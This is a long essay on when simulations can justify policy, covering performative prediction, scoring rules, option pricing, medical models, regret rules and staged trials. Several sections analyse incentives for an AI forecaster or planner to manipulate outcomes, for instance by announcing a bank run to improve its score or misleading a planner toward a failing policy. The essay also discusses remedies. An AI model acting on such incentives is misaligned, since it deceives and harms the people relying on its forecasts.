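The "real environment" in these tests was itself a physics simulation, and nobody seems to have tried the method on a society. This would be hard because the program has to test policies whose effects the simulator predicts badly. Unlike a robot, which can fall over a million times, a government can't keep trying the taxes whose effects it knows least about, and people would remember the previous attempts. Without such data, the method loses its main advantage. Dann and colleagues state that their guarantee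 doesn't hold if the data don't cover the situations a policy would reach by exploiting the simulator's errors.

### When to run a real experiment

A government could run a few well-chosen experiments instead. Parikh and colleagues study when these are worth their cost, using a simulation of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days. An operator starts with a simulator that was accurate in the past, but demand may have changed since. The operator can keep the original policy, update the simulator with ordinary sales data, try unusual orders anywhere at any time, or run a randomised experiment on some of the machines. The operator limits how much the experiments may cost, as estimated by the simulator.

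When mistakes were cheap, no method beat the original policy by more than a few percent. When mistakes were expensive and demand had changed at only a few machines, updating from ordinary sales was usually enough. Experiments helped most when mistakes were expensive and demand had changed at many machines. The table shows results for one group of these last cases, where ordinary sales didn't reveal the increase in demand, and for cases where nothing had changed. All figures are relative to the original policy.

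| Method | Demand rose widely (median) | Nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Update from ordinary sales | +51% | – |
| Randomised experiments | +72% | about 2% worse than updating from sales |
| Unrestricted trials, choosing at random among plausible models | +50% | −87% to −96% |
| Unrestricted trials, favouring uncertain options | +35% | −16% to −30% |

Experiments did best in the first case and caused little loss in the second, where unrestricted trials were disastrous. But finding out whether an untried action has become better always risks some loss. Parikh and colleagues prove that limiting the loss from experiments also limits the chance of detecting a change that only those experiments could reveal.

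They also compared ways of choosing which experiments to run. Where experiments were most useful, picking the ones with the highest simulated gain worked no better than picking at random. The simulator was still useful for deciding whether to experiment at all and for estimating the cost. This is a concern if an AI planner is to design its own tests, because a simulator that is wrong about a policy may also be wrong about what a test of that policy would show.

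The study used no real data, and policy experiments would be harder in several ways. Parikh and colleagues assume that the simulator was exactly right about the past, which is not true of any simulation of society. There are also far fewer towns to experiment on than identical vending machines, and the advantage of experiments over updating from sales was smaller in smaller fleets. They also assume that what happens at one machine doesn't affect the others. If one town raises its sales tax, some residents will shop in the next town, so the experiment changes the results in both.

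## What happens when a prediction changes what it predicts?

A forecast can fail even if the simulator behind it has no errors, because people read the forecast and change their plans. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation system after a concert. If it tells everyone that a country road is the fastest way home, the road fills up and stops being the fastest. Researchers call a forecast that influences its own outcome a performative prediction. Such a forecast can also make itself come true, as when a warning that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw so much money that it does fail.

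### Can a public forecast still come true?

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them wrong (Perdomo 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), showed that this was too pessimistic.

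Suppose a party would win 48 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some voters desert a party that seems to be losing. The party loses a fifth of a point for each point the published forecast is below 50. If a pollster publishes 48, the party gets 47.6 and the forecast is slightly wrong, but if the pollster publishes 47.5, the party gets 47.5 and the forecast is correct.

Mathematicians call 47.5 a fixed point, meaning a forecast P for which f(P) = P, where f(P) is the result when the pollster publishes P. At least one fixed point must exist if the result always lies between 0 and 100 and never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. The result can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100, so the result and the forecast must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 100. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both papers used, extends this to forecasts of many quantities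 at once.

But governments often change policy abruptly when a forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose a ministry closes schools whenever the forecast is at least 100 hospital admissions a day, and that there will be 60 a day if schools close and 140 if they stay open. A forecast of 100 or more leads to 60 admissions, and a lower one leads to 140, so no single forecast can be right. The forecaster could still help by publishing both numbers and stating which one applies if schools close and which if they stay open.

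Even when a fixed point exists, forecasters may not be able to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that forecasters in Grunberg and Modigliani's model would have to know how the whole market works, including how much suppliers will believe them. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in a more general model of markets, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless forecasters use only a very narrow class of data.

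In Palacio-Vera's own model, the effect of a public forecast depends on whether people avoid or copy what they expect others to do. Drivers, for example, try to avoid the road they expect others to take. When enough people behave like this and learn from their mistakes, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. Bank customers tend to do what they expect others to do. When everyone behaves like that and believes the forecast, it can come true even if nobody could have predicted the outcome in private. A planner should therefore be more careful about announcing a bank failure than a traffic jam, because the announcement may cause the failure.

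### Learning from the last forecast

Forecasters who don't know how people will react can try to learn from their errors. Suppose a hospital's weekly load is 100 patients minus half the published forecast, because people take more care when the forecast is high. The forecaster publishes 0 in the first week and the previous week's load in each week after that.

| Week | Published forecast | Actual load | Forecast minus load |
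|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | +50 |
| 3 | 50 | 75 | −25 |
| 4 | 75 | 62.5 | +12.5 |
| 5 | 62.5 | 68.75 | −6.25 |

The forecasts approach 66.7, the solution of F = 100 − F/2. They alternate above and below it, and each is half as far from it as the one before.

This works because the load moves by less than the forecast does. Suppose people react more strongly, so that the load is 250 minus one and a half times the forecast. The fixed point, where the forecast is correct, is now 100. A forecaster who starts at 90 will see loads of 115, 77.5, 134, 49 and 176. Each update moves further from the correct forecast, until the hospital alternates between no patients and 250. If the load moves by exactly as much as the forecast, the errors stay the same size.

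Adjusting the forecast in smaller steps can help. If the forecaster moves only halfway from the old forecast towards the latest load, the forecasts in the second example go from 90 to 102.5, then to 99.4, and soon settle at 100.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of this process for machine learning. A model has parameters θ, which in the hospital example are just the published number. D(θ) is the distribution of the data that appear once people have reacted to the model, and ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss, or penalty for error, on a piece of data Z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

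PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model brings about. Retraining a stable model on that data gives the same model, so a stable model is the equivalent of a fixed point.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

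ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data can move, on average, when the parameters change by one unit. γ is a lower limit on the loss function's curvature, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes. Each round of retraining then cuts the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of what it was. If the loss is the squared error, β and γ are equal, so the reaction has to be weaker than one for one, as in the hospital example. If any of the conditions fails, retraining never converges in some cases.

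### The best score can go to a wrong forecast

Stable and optimal models can differ, and the difference matters for anyone who rewards a forecaster for accuracy. Banks charge more for loans that look risky, which makes the borrowers more likely to default. Suppose a borrower has a 70 percent chance of defaulting if the bank's forecast is 50 percent, and each 5-point increase in the forecast raises that chance by 1 point. The honest forecast is 75 percent, because that forecast makes the true chance 75 percent.

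Such forecasts are commonly scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The honest forecast of 75 percent has an expected score of 0.1875. A forecast of 83 percent has a better expected score, 0.1833, even though the true chance would then be only 77 percent. The exaggeration makes a default more likely and therefore easier to predict, which improves the score by more than the error worsens it. Perdomo and colleagues, who give a similar example with a biased coin, would call the 75 percent forecast stable and the 83 percent forecast optimal. They also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the reaction is weak and the loss function is well behaved.

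Scores can also favour one honest forecast over another. Suppose a forecaster announces a 5 percent chance that a bank will fail, customers stay calm, and the true chance is 5 percent. If the forecaster instead announces 99 percent, customers panic and the true chance is 99 percent. When a forecast equals the true probability p, its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is p(1 − p). That is 0.0475 for the 5 percent forecast and 0.0099 for the 99 percent forecast. A forecaster who cared only about the score would announce 99 percent and cause the panic, because the outcome would then be more certain.

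When people fear an event, their reaction can cause it. During the stock market crash of October 1987, banks that expected trading firms to go bankrupt refused to lend to them, which threatened to bankrupt the firms (MacKenzie, *An Engine, Not a Camera*, 2006).

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a more detailed example, in which a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run and the chance of a run rises smoothly with the forecast. The formula for that chance has three fixed points, at 10, 60 and 90 percent. The table also includes the forecasts that would get the best Brier score at either end of the scale.

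| Forecast of a run | True chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

The best score goes to announcing that a run is certain. That forecast is both inaccurate and disastrous for the bank.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. But *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on such rules assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes, an assumption John McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. Oesterheld and colleagues show that without this assumption, for every strictly proper rule there is some reaction to forecasts under which the only honest forecast doesn't get the best score. They also simulated 948 random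 reactions with five possible outcomes. The best-scoring forecast was typically about as inaccurate as a forecast that puts one outcome's probability 7 percentage points too high and another's 7 points too low. Because the reactions were invented, the simulation is weak evidence of how large the errors would be in practice.

These results concern the incentive to manipulate outcomes, and they don't show that any existing AI system does so. A system trained only on questions about the past can't improve its score by changing the answers. The incentive appears when developers reward a system for the accuracy of forecasts that people have already acted on, as they might if they kept training an AI planner while it was in use.

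### Can the incentive be removed?

One approach is to change the scoring rule. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth, if the forecast's influence is limited. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might have millions of dollars at stake near a probability of two-thirds and only a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but only in a specific model of events with two outcomes.

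Changing how the system learns seems more promising. During training, a program can treat the outcome as given and adjust only the forecast, so that the system never gets credit for changing the outcome. Programmers can do this with a stop-gradient, an instruction to ignore one path of influence when calculating how to improve the model. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* discusses this method. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this kind of training leads to honest forecasts under suitable conditions, and that a prediction market comes close to honest forecasts if each trader has little influence.

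This removes the reward for causing a bank run, but the run could still happen. In the newspaper example, a system that keeps retraining will end up at 10 percent if its first forecast is 55 percent, and at 90 percent if its first forecast is 65 percent. A system first trained during a panic could therefore keep the panic going with honest forecasts.

Another proposal is to ask an AI system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The system then can't gain by influencing people, but a government that plans to publish the forecast also needs to know what will happen after it does. And somebody has to withhold some of the forecasts to check whether they were right.

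A planner could instead ask for a separate forecast for each policy. Kehrenberg and colleagues similarly suggest that a bank predict a loan's risk of default at each interest rate. This accounts for a forecast's effect through the policy, but not for people's reactions to the forecast itself.

Using forecasts to choose between policies can also give the forecaster an incentive to mislead the planner. Suppose policy A has a 60 percent chance of success and policy B has a 5 percent chance. The planner adopts the policy with the better forecast, then scores only that forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the planner adopts A and the expected Brier score is 0.24, where lower is better. If the forecaster says that A is sure to fail but forecasts B honestly, the planner adopts B and the expected score is 0.0475. The forecaster therefore gets a better score by steering the planner towards a policy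 that will almost certainly fail. Oesterheld and colleagues trace this problem to work by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm in 2010, and describe a proposed solution in which the planner sometimes chooses at random. Governments would find random choices hard to accept for important policies.

### How option prices came to match a formula

The best-documented case of a model changing the world it describes comes from finance. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price up to a set date. In 1973, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost, and a large options exchange opened in Chicago. According to *An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003), prices on the exchange at first differed from the formula's prices by even more than those in the older New York market did. By the second half of the 1970s, the differences had become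 too small to matter economically.

Traders had started using the formula. Black sold them sheets of theoretical prices, which they used to find options that were expensive compared with others on the same share. They sold those and bought the cheaper ones, which pushed prices towards those the formula predicted.

The formula also helped make its own assumptions more realistic. It assumes that traders can borrow freely, which American rules prevented in 1973. Regulators later let options dealers borrow the full price of shares they bought to offset their risks, as long as they held roughly the number given by the theory. A lawyer for the exchange recalled that the theory had also helped options lose their reputation as gambling. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) concludes that the theory succeeded because markets changed to fit it, not because it described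 a pattern that already existed.

The formula's fit to option prices became worse again after the crash of 1987. MacKenzie uses this to answer the objection that the formula was simply correct and traders took a few years to learn it. The formula assumes that very large price movements are extremely rare. On that assumption, the fall in share-index futures on 19 October had a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁶⁰. Option prices have departed systematically from the formula since then.

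This is good evidence that the earlier fit depended on the circumstances of the time, but weaker evidence of how much the formula itself contributed, because new technology was also making trading cheaper and there was no similar market without the formula for comparison. Still, a researcher who tested the formula only on prices from the late 1970s would have trusted it far too much.

### Did COVID-19 projections make people more careful?

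Sweden's first wave and England's reopening showed that people were often cautious during the pandemic without being ordered to be. It is much harder to tell how much of this caution was a response to projections. People also saw reports of full hospitals, knew others who had fallen ill and heard advice from officials, and all of these became more alarming at the same time as the projections did. People might have been just as cautious if the modellers had published nothing.

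The influence of projections on governments is easier to trace. Imperial projected half a million deaths if the government took no measures, and this projection helped lead the government to act.

Some epidemic models now include people's caution, usually as a response to recent infections or deaths. This is an improvement, but a model built this way still leaves out the effect of its own forecast. A projection of 1,000 deaths next month may frighten people today, but the model includes only their reaction to last week's 50 deaths.

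### Medical models that stay accurate while doing harm

A medical prediction can determine what happens to a patient. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives the example of a model that predicts whether seriously ill patients will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to stop life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted.

A model used in this way can look better as it does more harm. Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients with an aggressive disease, of whom 60 die, and 100 with a milder one, of whom 20 die. A model learns these risks. Doctors then decide that treating the aggressive disease is futile and stop treating it, so 90 of the next 100 patients with that disease die.

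| | Before doctors use the model | After they use it | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk, aggressive disease | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Actual deaths, aggressive disease | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Predicted risk, milder disease | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Actual deaths, milder disease | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 71% | 85% | 85% |
| Average Brier score | 0.200 | 0.170 | 0.125 |

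The row on pairs shows a common test of medical models. It takes every pair of patients in which one died and the other survived, and counts how often the model assigned the higher risk to the one who died, with ties counting as half. The model does better on this test and on the Brier score, although 30 more people have died. Anyone comparing the predicted 60 percent with the actual 90 percent would notice a problem, but might conclude that the model was too optimistic. Retraining fixes the mismatch. The retrained model is well calibrated and performatively stable, but it gives doctors even more reason to withhold treatment.

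Fybish and Susnjak contrast this with models that predict which patients will soon return to hospital. Suppose one correctly gives a group of patients a 40 percent risk of returning. The hospital arranges extra follow-up care for them, and only 20 percent return. The prediction now looks twice as high as it should have been. If the hospital retrains the model on the new data, it will predict 20 percent and appear accurate, and the hospital may stop the follow-up care that had kept the figure low.

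*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) distinguishes the effect of starting to use a model from the effect of retraining it. Retraining a stable model changes almost nothing, but this doesn't show whether a hospital should have started using it. According to the paper, the theory of Perdomo and colleagues can't answer that question because it has no way to represent a world without the model. A model could instead predict what would happen if nobody used it. For the readmission patients, the predicted risk would stay at 40 percent however well the follow-up care worked. Estimating that risk from data collected once the model is in use requires assumptions about how the model influences treatment.

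### Why track records become misleading

The same problem arises when validating any simulation that informs policy. Suppose there are 1,000 new infections, and each infected person would infect 1.5 others if behaviour did not change. Model A uses the correct rate and predicts about 7,600 new infections after five rounds of transmission. Model B wrongly assumes that each person infects 0.9 others and predicts about 590. The government publishes A's forecast, people cut their contacts by 40 percent, and there are about 590 new infections, as B predicted.

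Model A now seems to have been wrong by a factor of 13, while B looks almost perfect. A planner who trusted the model with the better record would use B in the next epidemic and announce that infections were about to fall. People would see no reason to be careful, and there would be 7,600 infections. More generally, Palacio-Vera points out that people's belief in a prediction can make a false one come true or a correct one fail.

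The problem also affects later models. Anyone who fits a model to the 590 infections without allowing for the warning will conclude that the virus spreads slowly. This resembles the Lucas critique, except that a forecast rather than a new policy changed people's behaviour. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) gives examples from public services. A Mexican social programme used a model to decide which households to help, and the help changed the households whose data the model would later use. A clinic used another model to decide which HIV patients to contact, and the contact became part of the records used to train the next model.

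More data shaped by earlier forecasts can make a model more confident without making it more accurate about what would happen without those forecasts. A planner would at least need to record each forecast, who saw it and what they did next. Analysts can then try to estimate how people reacted to the forecasts, although this will be hard if everyone saw every forecast.

De Unánue and Sobrino argue that institutions should judge a model by whether using it improves on what they did before, not by its accuracy. In one of their examples, a model meant to reduce the number of people in jail before trial had to do better than the rule that court services already used. For the mortality model, this is a better test than accuracy, because the model would clearly fail it. But the test is hard to apply, because the institution needs to know what would have happened under the old rule, and De Unánue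 and Sobrino acknowledge that nobody can observe that once the model is in use. A model may also pass because its warnings happened to frighten people into doing the right thing, which may not work for the next policy.

### What the theory offers a planner

Theorists now know much more about finding honest forecasts than about finding good ones. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can efficiently learn predictions that stay calibrated however people react, even if a tiny change in the forecast causes a large change in their behaviour. This takes roughly as much data as ordinary machine learning, where predictions don't affect outcomes. The method relies on choosing some forecasts at random. In the example of the ministry that closes schools when the forecast reaches 100, the forecaster could toss a coin to decide whether to publish 100 or 99.9. Admissions would be 60 after the first and 140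 after the second, so both forecasts and admissions would average about 100.

Each of those forecasts would be wrong by about 40 admissions. Perdomo makes the same criticism of calibration in general, showing that a predictor can pass every test in a very broad class and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. The method also needs many separate predictions and outcomes, which a hospital can supply if it assesses thousands of patients a year, but not a government facing one national epidemic.

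Finding the performatively optimal model is usually harder still. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a forecaster can check whether a model is stable by using it once and retraining it. Checking whether it is optimal means comparing it with every other model, each on the data that its own use would produce. A government would have to try out many different forecasts on the public to do this.

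Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a forecaster who knows the reaction well enough to simulate it can do all the retraining inside the simulation. An AI planner could publish imaginary forecasts to simulated people until it found one that came true. The answer would depend on whether simulated people respond to a forecast as real people do, and nobody has shown that they do. If the simulated people reacted as in the first hospital example but real people reacted as in the second, the planner would confidently publish a forecast of 66.7 and the hospital would receive 150 patients.

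The basic theory also assumes that people have no memory. In the model of Perdomo and colleagues, publishing the same forecast twice produces the same distribution of outcomes both times. Researchers have developed versions in which the past matters. A planner would need one of these, because people who have heard several false alarms may ignore the next warning.

Memory matters most if a planner might use forecasts to steer people. In the first hospital example, the honest forecast leads to 66.7 patients, but a false forecast of 100 would reduce the load to 50. An AI planner rewarded for keeping hospitals empty would learn to exaggerate. Fybish and Susnjak describe a dispute about whether to welcome such influence or cancel it out. They report the philosopher Donal Khosrowi's view that neither approach is satisfactory, because choosing forecasts for their effects can destroy their credibility,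 while cancelling out all influence gives up benefits such as preventive care. The planner could calculate the effect of losing credibility. If exaggeration halved the public's response, so that the load was 100 minus a quarter of the forecast, the honest forecast would rise from 66.7 patients to 80, and even a false forecast of 100 would leave the hospital with 75.

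## What would justify acting on a simulation?

No single test can show that a simulation is good enough to choose a policy, because every test misses some kinds of error. A planner can run several, starting with the easiest to run, and set the simulation aside as soon as it fails one.

Take a government that is considering weekly coaching for unemployed people. In its simulation, coaching raises the share who are in work six months later from 40 to 46 percent. Coaching costs £600 per person and the government values each extra person in work at £20,000, so the policy is worth its cost if the effect is at least 3 percentage points. The government could check the simulation in this order:

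| Check | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| State the intended use and the tolerable error | Using a model for a question it was not built for | A wrong answer to the right question |
| Compare with a simple baseline | Complexity that adds nothing | Errors about policies unlike any in the comparison |
| Predict a real trial's result in advance | A wrong estimate of the policy's effect | Effects that appear only nationwide or after many years |
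| Vary the structure as well as the parameters | A result that depends on one doubtful assumption | Something that every version leaves out |
| Stay within conditions the evidence covers | High scores in situations nobody has observed | Changes since somebody collected the evidence |

### Checks that need no new data

The planner first writes down what the simulation is for and how large an error would be acceptable. Here the purpose is to decide whether to pay for coaching, and the simulation could overstate the effect by up to 3 points without making that decision wrong. *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), an instruction from the US Department of Defense, lets officials approve a simulation only for a specific use. They must state the type of problem, how they will run the model and which outputs they will rely on. Britain's Government Analysis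 Function wants analysts to agree an acceptable margin of error with whoever requested the work before starting it. Otherwise it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever error the model made was acceptable.

An AI planner also needs this statement to limit its search. A model that is good enough for deciding whether to offer coaching may be useless for evaluating a policy that the planner invents, such as stopping the benefits of anyone who misses a session.

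The baseline for judging a simulation could be the average effect of similar schemes in past trials. If coaching has typically raised employment by 2 percentage points, the simulation has to predict the results of individual coaching schemes better than a constant guess of 2 points. The comparison should test how well it predicts the effects of policies rather than levels of employment or spending, because the Chinese household simulator that forecast spending best also gave an implausible estimate of the effect of a tax cut.

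### Predicting a real trial

A randomised trial can test the predicted effect directly. Before anyone knows the result, the planner registers only one prediction with someone outside the project. If it registered twenty, it could later cite whichever came closest.

The trial has to be large enough to detect a prediction error that matters. With 1,000 people in each group, the measured effect has a margin of error of about 4.3 points, so the trial could not reliably tell an effect of 6 points from one of 3. With 10,000 in each group, the margin falls to about 1.4 points. Several smaller trials of similar schemes could also provide enough evidence, and would show whether the simulation can predict which schemes work best.

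At least one trial should test the policy the planner chose, because a search tends to pick a policy whose benefits the simulator overestimates.

Even an accurate prediction of a trial's result can overstate the effect on total employment. Suppose half of the jobs that coached people find would otherwise have gone to other unemployed people. A small trial would measure an effect of 6 points, because most of the people who lost out would not be in it. The true effect on employment would be only 3 points, which just covers the cost.

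### Changing the model and limiting the search

To check for such problems, the modellers can build versions of the simulation that work differently. In a version with a fixed number of vacancies, coaching changes who gets the jobs but not how many people work, so its overall effect is zero however good the modellers assume the coaching is. Modellers who use language-model agents should also reword the prompts and personas, as in a robustness audit.

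Agreement between versions of a simulation is reassuring only if they could have disagreed. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and other American bank regulators issued in April 2026, warns that models can fail together when they rely on the same assumptions, data or methods. When the versions disagree, the planner should see either their separate results or a pooled range that preserves the disagreement, like the one used in the American epidemic projections.

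The planner then checks whether the evidence covers the conditions that the policy would create. If the trials took place when unemployment was between 4 and 7 percent, they provide little evidence about coaching in a recession with 12 percent unemployment. Requiring conditions to be familiar in every respect isn't practical. If ten independent factors matter and the evidence covers 90 percent of the likely values of each, a new situation has a 35 percent chance of being familiar in all ten. With twenty factors, the chance is 12 percent. Somebody therefore has to judge which differences are important.

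This check makes the simulator harder to exploit, but it also rules out some good new ideas, unless training the simulator against an adversary and on data from unfamiliar conditions widens the safe range of policies. Familiar policies can also become outdated. Parikh and colleagues prove that when the result of an untried action changes and the planner's ordinary data don't show it, the planner's losses relative to the best policy can grow with the square of time.

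### When the surviving models disagree

Several models may pass these checks and still differ in which policy scores best. Here are the scores of three policies in two models. A policy's regret is the gap between its score and the best policy's score in the same model.

| Policy | Score, model 1 | Score, model 2 | Regret, model 1 | Regret, model 2 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 0 | 55 | 55 |
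| B | 80 | 70 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 75 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

A planner that trusts the first model will choose A. The minimax regret rule, which goes back to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage, is to choose the policy whose worst regret is smallest. That policy is B, which is never the best but is always within 20 points of the best.

The rule doesn't need the probability that each model is right, which is useful when nobody can estimate it. If the planner has a rough estimate, it can check whether using it would change the choice. B has the highest average score if the first model has between a 20 and a 71 percent chance of being right. The planner would have to be more than 71 percent sure of the first model to justify A.

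The main objection is that the result depends on which policies and models are on the list. Suppose a search adds policy D, which scores 140 in the first model and 0 in the second. This raises the regret of every other policy in the first model. The worst regrets become 55 for A, 60 for B, 80 for C and 75 for D, so the planner switches from B to A. This is especially dangerous for an AI planner, because if D scored 140 only by exploiting an error in the first model, that error would affect the choice even though the planner rejected D.

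Adding a model can have the same effect. If A, B and C score 90, 30 and 80 in a third model, the rule chooses C. A far-fetched model counts as much as a well-tested one, so whoever draws up the list can strongly influence the result. A planner can reduce this problem by setting the criteria for inclusion before it sees any scores, and by reporting how the choice changes when it removes each model or policy. It could instead choose the policy with the highest average score. Adding a policy like D would not affect that choice, but the planner would need a probability for each model to calculate the average.

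### Robust decision making

In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the institute's combat modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for insight rather than prediction. The sceptics wondered what such insights were worth if nobody could trust the predictions.

One answer is robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed later. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions, not better predictions. Analysts run a proposed policy under thousands of combinations of assumptions, then look for the conditions that best separate the runs where it meets its goals from those where it fails. Decision makers judge whether these conditions are plausible enough to worry about, and the analysts revise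 the policy and test it again. The final policy often includes something to monitor and a level that triggers a prepared response. The government in the coaching example might find that coaching fails when vacancies are scarce, and plan to pay for temporary jobs instead if vacancies fall below a certain number.

One advantage is that people can agree on a policy as long as they agree on which failures are worth preventing, even if they disagree about how likely each future is.

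The best-documented public use is a study of the Colorado River, which supplies water and power to nearly 40 million people. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states began the study in 2010 to find out whether the river could meet their needs until 2060. They combined many possible patterns of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs operate, which gave 23,508 futures. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. Under existing policies, that goal was at risk if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. The historical record already contained such conditions.

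The study then tested four packages of measures, including conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. Each year, a simulated manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the flow over the previous five years. If they had dropped too low, the manager started the next measure on the list. One package contained only the measures shared by two others, one meant to secure the water supply and one meant to protect the environment, so people with either priority had reason to support it.

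This is a much better use of a simulation than ranking policies under one forecast. But the study ran all 23,508 futures through the same model of the river system, so a structural error in that model would affect every run. The share of runs in which a policy fails also depends on which futures the analysts included, so it isn't the policy's probability of failure. Including more dry futures would have raised the share.

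It is hard to know whether the method leads to better decisions, since nobody can see how the states would have managed the river without it. Its developers want more evaluation of its effects. They designed it to help people deliberate, and explicitly not to have a computer recommend a ranking. An AI planner that automated the whole process would remove the step in which people decide which failures matter.

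### Introducing a policy in stages

If the checks are encouraging, the government can start small. In the coaching example, it could draw lots to decide the order in which 40 towns get coaching, with 8 starting in the first year, 16 in the second and 16 in the third. The towns still waiting serve as a comparison group. Because the lottery is between towns, the comparison also accounts for jobs that coached people take from their neighbours. If coaching proves useless, the government will have paid for it in only a fifth of the towns during the first year.

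The government should decide in advance how long each stage will last and what result would end the scheme. Parikh and colleagues warn that losses from open-ended exploration can lead to a state from which there is no recovery.

Introducing a policy in stages helps only if the government can still reverse it. It can stop hiring coaches, but it can't easily reopen a hospital after the staff have left. The comparison group also shrinks at each stage and disappears in the third year, so the lottery can't measure effects that take a decade to appear. Employers who know coaching is coming to their town may delay hiring until it arrives, which would make coaching look better than it is.

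The government can also randomise who sees a prediction, which is the most direct way to deal with predictions that change their own outcomes. For the mortality model that led doctors to stop treating an aggressive disease, researchers could run the model in every hospital but show its predictions to doctors in only a randomly chosen half. Deaths in the hospitals where doctors don't see the predictions would show whether the model is accurate, and any extra deaths in the other hospitals would show the harm from using it.

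The government can test a planner as a whole by randomising whether it follows the planner's advice. It would list the towns for which the planner and the officials recommend different policies, then draw lots to decide whose choice each town gets. It can leave out towns where they agree, because the outcome would be the same either way. This tests the search as well as the simulator, so a planner that tends to pick policies the simulator overrates should do badly. The trial can't test a national forecast, because people in every town will hear about the forecast.

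### Where nobody can run the trial

Some decisions don't allow a comparison group. An army can't fight the same war under two plans. A government can put different regions under different epidemic rules, but travellers will carry infections between them, and the results may arrive after the wave has passed. A constitution usually applies to a whole country, and its effects may take decades to appear. It can also take power away from the people who would want to reverse it.

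Parts of these decisions can still be tested. An army can test its supply system in exercises, a health ministry can randomise the wording of vaccination invitations, and a country can try out a voting system in local elections. But a good result for one part may not carry over to the whole. For example, the ministry can learn little about how people would respond to a lockdown from how they respond to an invitation.

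Without a trial of the whole policy, the planner has a weaker case for acting. It can still use the other checks, compare models built in different ways and prefer policies that can be changed later. Demanding more evidence isn't always safer, since people can die during the delay. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may urgently need a model before validation is finished. It advises such a bank to tell users about the model's limitations, and to restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely. The same approach seems sensible in an epidemic, as long as officials finish the validation later.

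### Who should do the checking?

Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for using language-model simulations in important decisions: policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, developers should not simulate people without their participation, and nobody should use a simulation without accountability.

Historical data reflect past discrimination, so a simulation fitted to them may not be neutral. If an employment office used to send immigrants only to low-paid jobs, a simulation fitted to its records may show that immigrants rarely find better ones. Once that result is in an official document, later modellers may treat it as fact and calibrate their own models to match it.

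Participation begins before the model is built, when the people affected help choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the assumptions about behaviour. Unemployed parents might point out that they can't attend weekly coaching without childcare, a need the modellers had forgotten. Participants would later compare the results with their own experience, and could formally challenge officials' interpretation of the results. But people can't always see what a policy does. Hardly anyone in a town would notice a 3-point rise in employment among people who had been out of work. Luo and colleagues therefore go too far when they count any difference between the model and a community's account as a failure of the model.

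For accountability, Luo and colleagues want a record of who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it. Whoever commissions it should not control the validation, and the people affected should have a way to contest its use. Otherwise the developer, the commissioning body and the policymaker can each blame the others when something goes wrong. Luo and colleagues also ask developers to publish regularly updated reports on how they built and tested a simulation and what happened when people used it.

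None of the accuracy checks deals with misuse. Luo and colleagues point out that a simulation of immigrants could help a government design better services or plan more effective deportations. A more accurate simulation would be more useful for both purposes.

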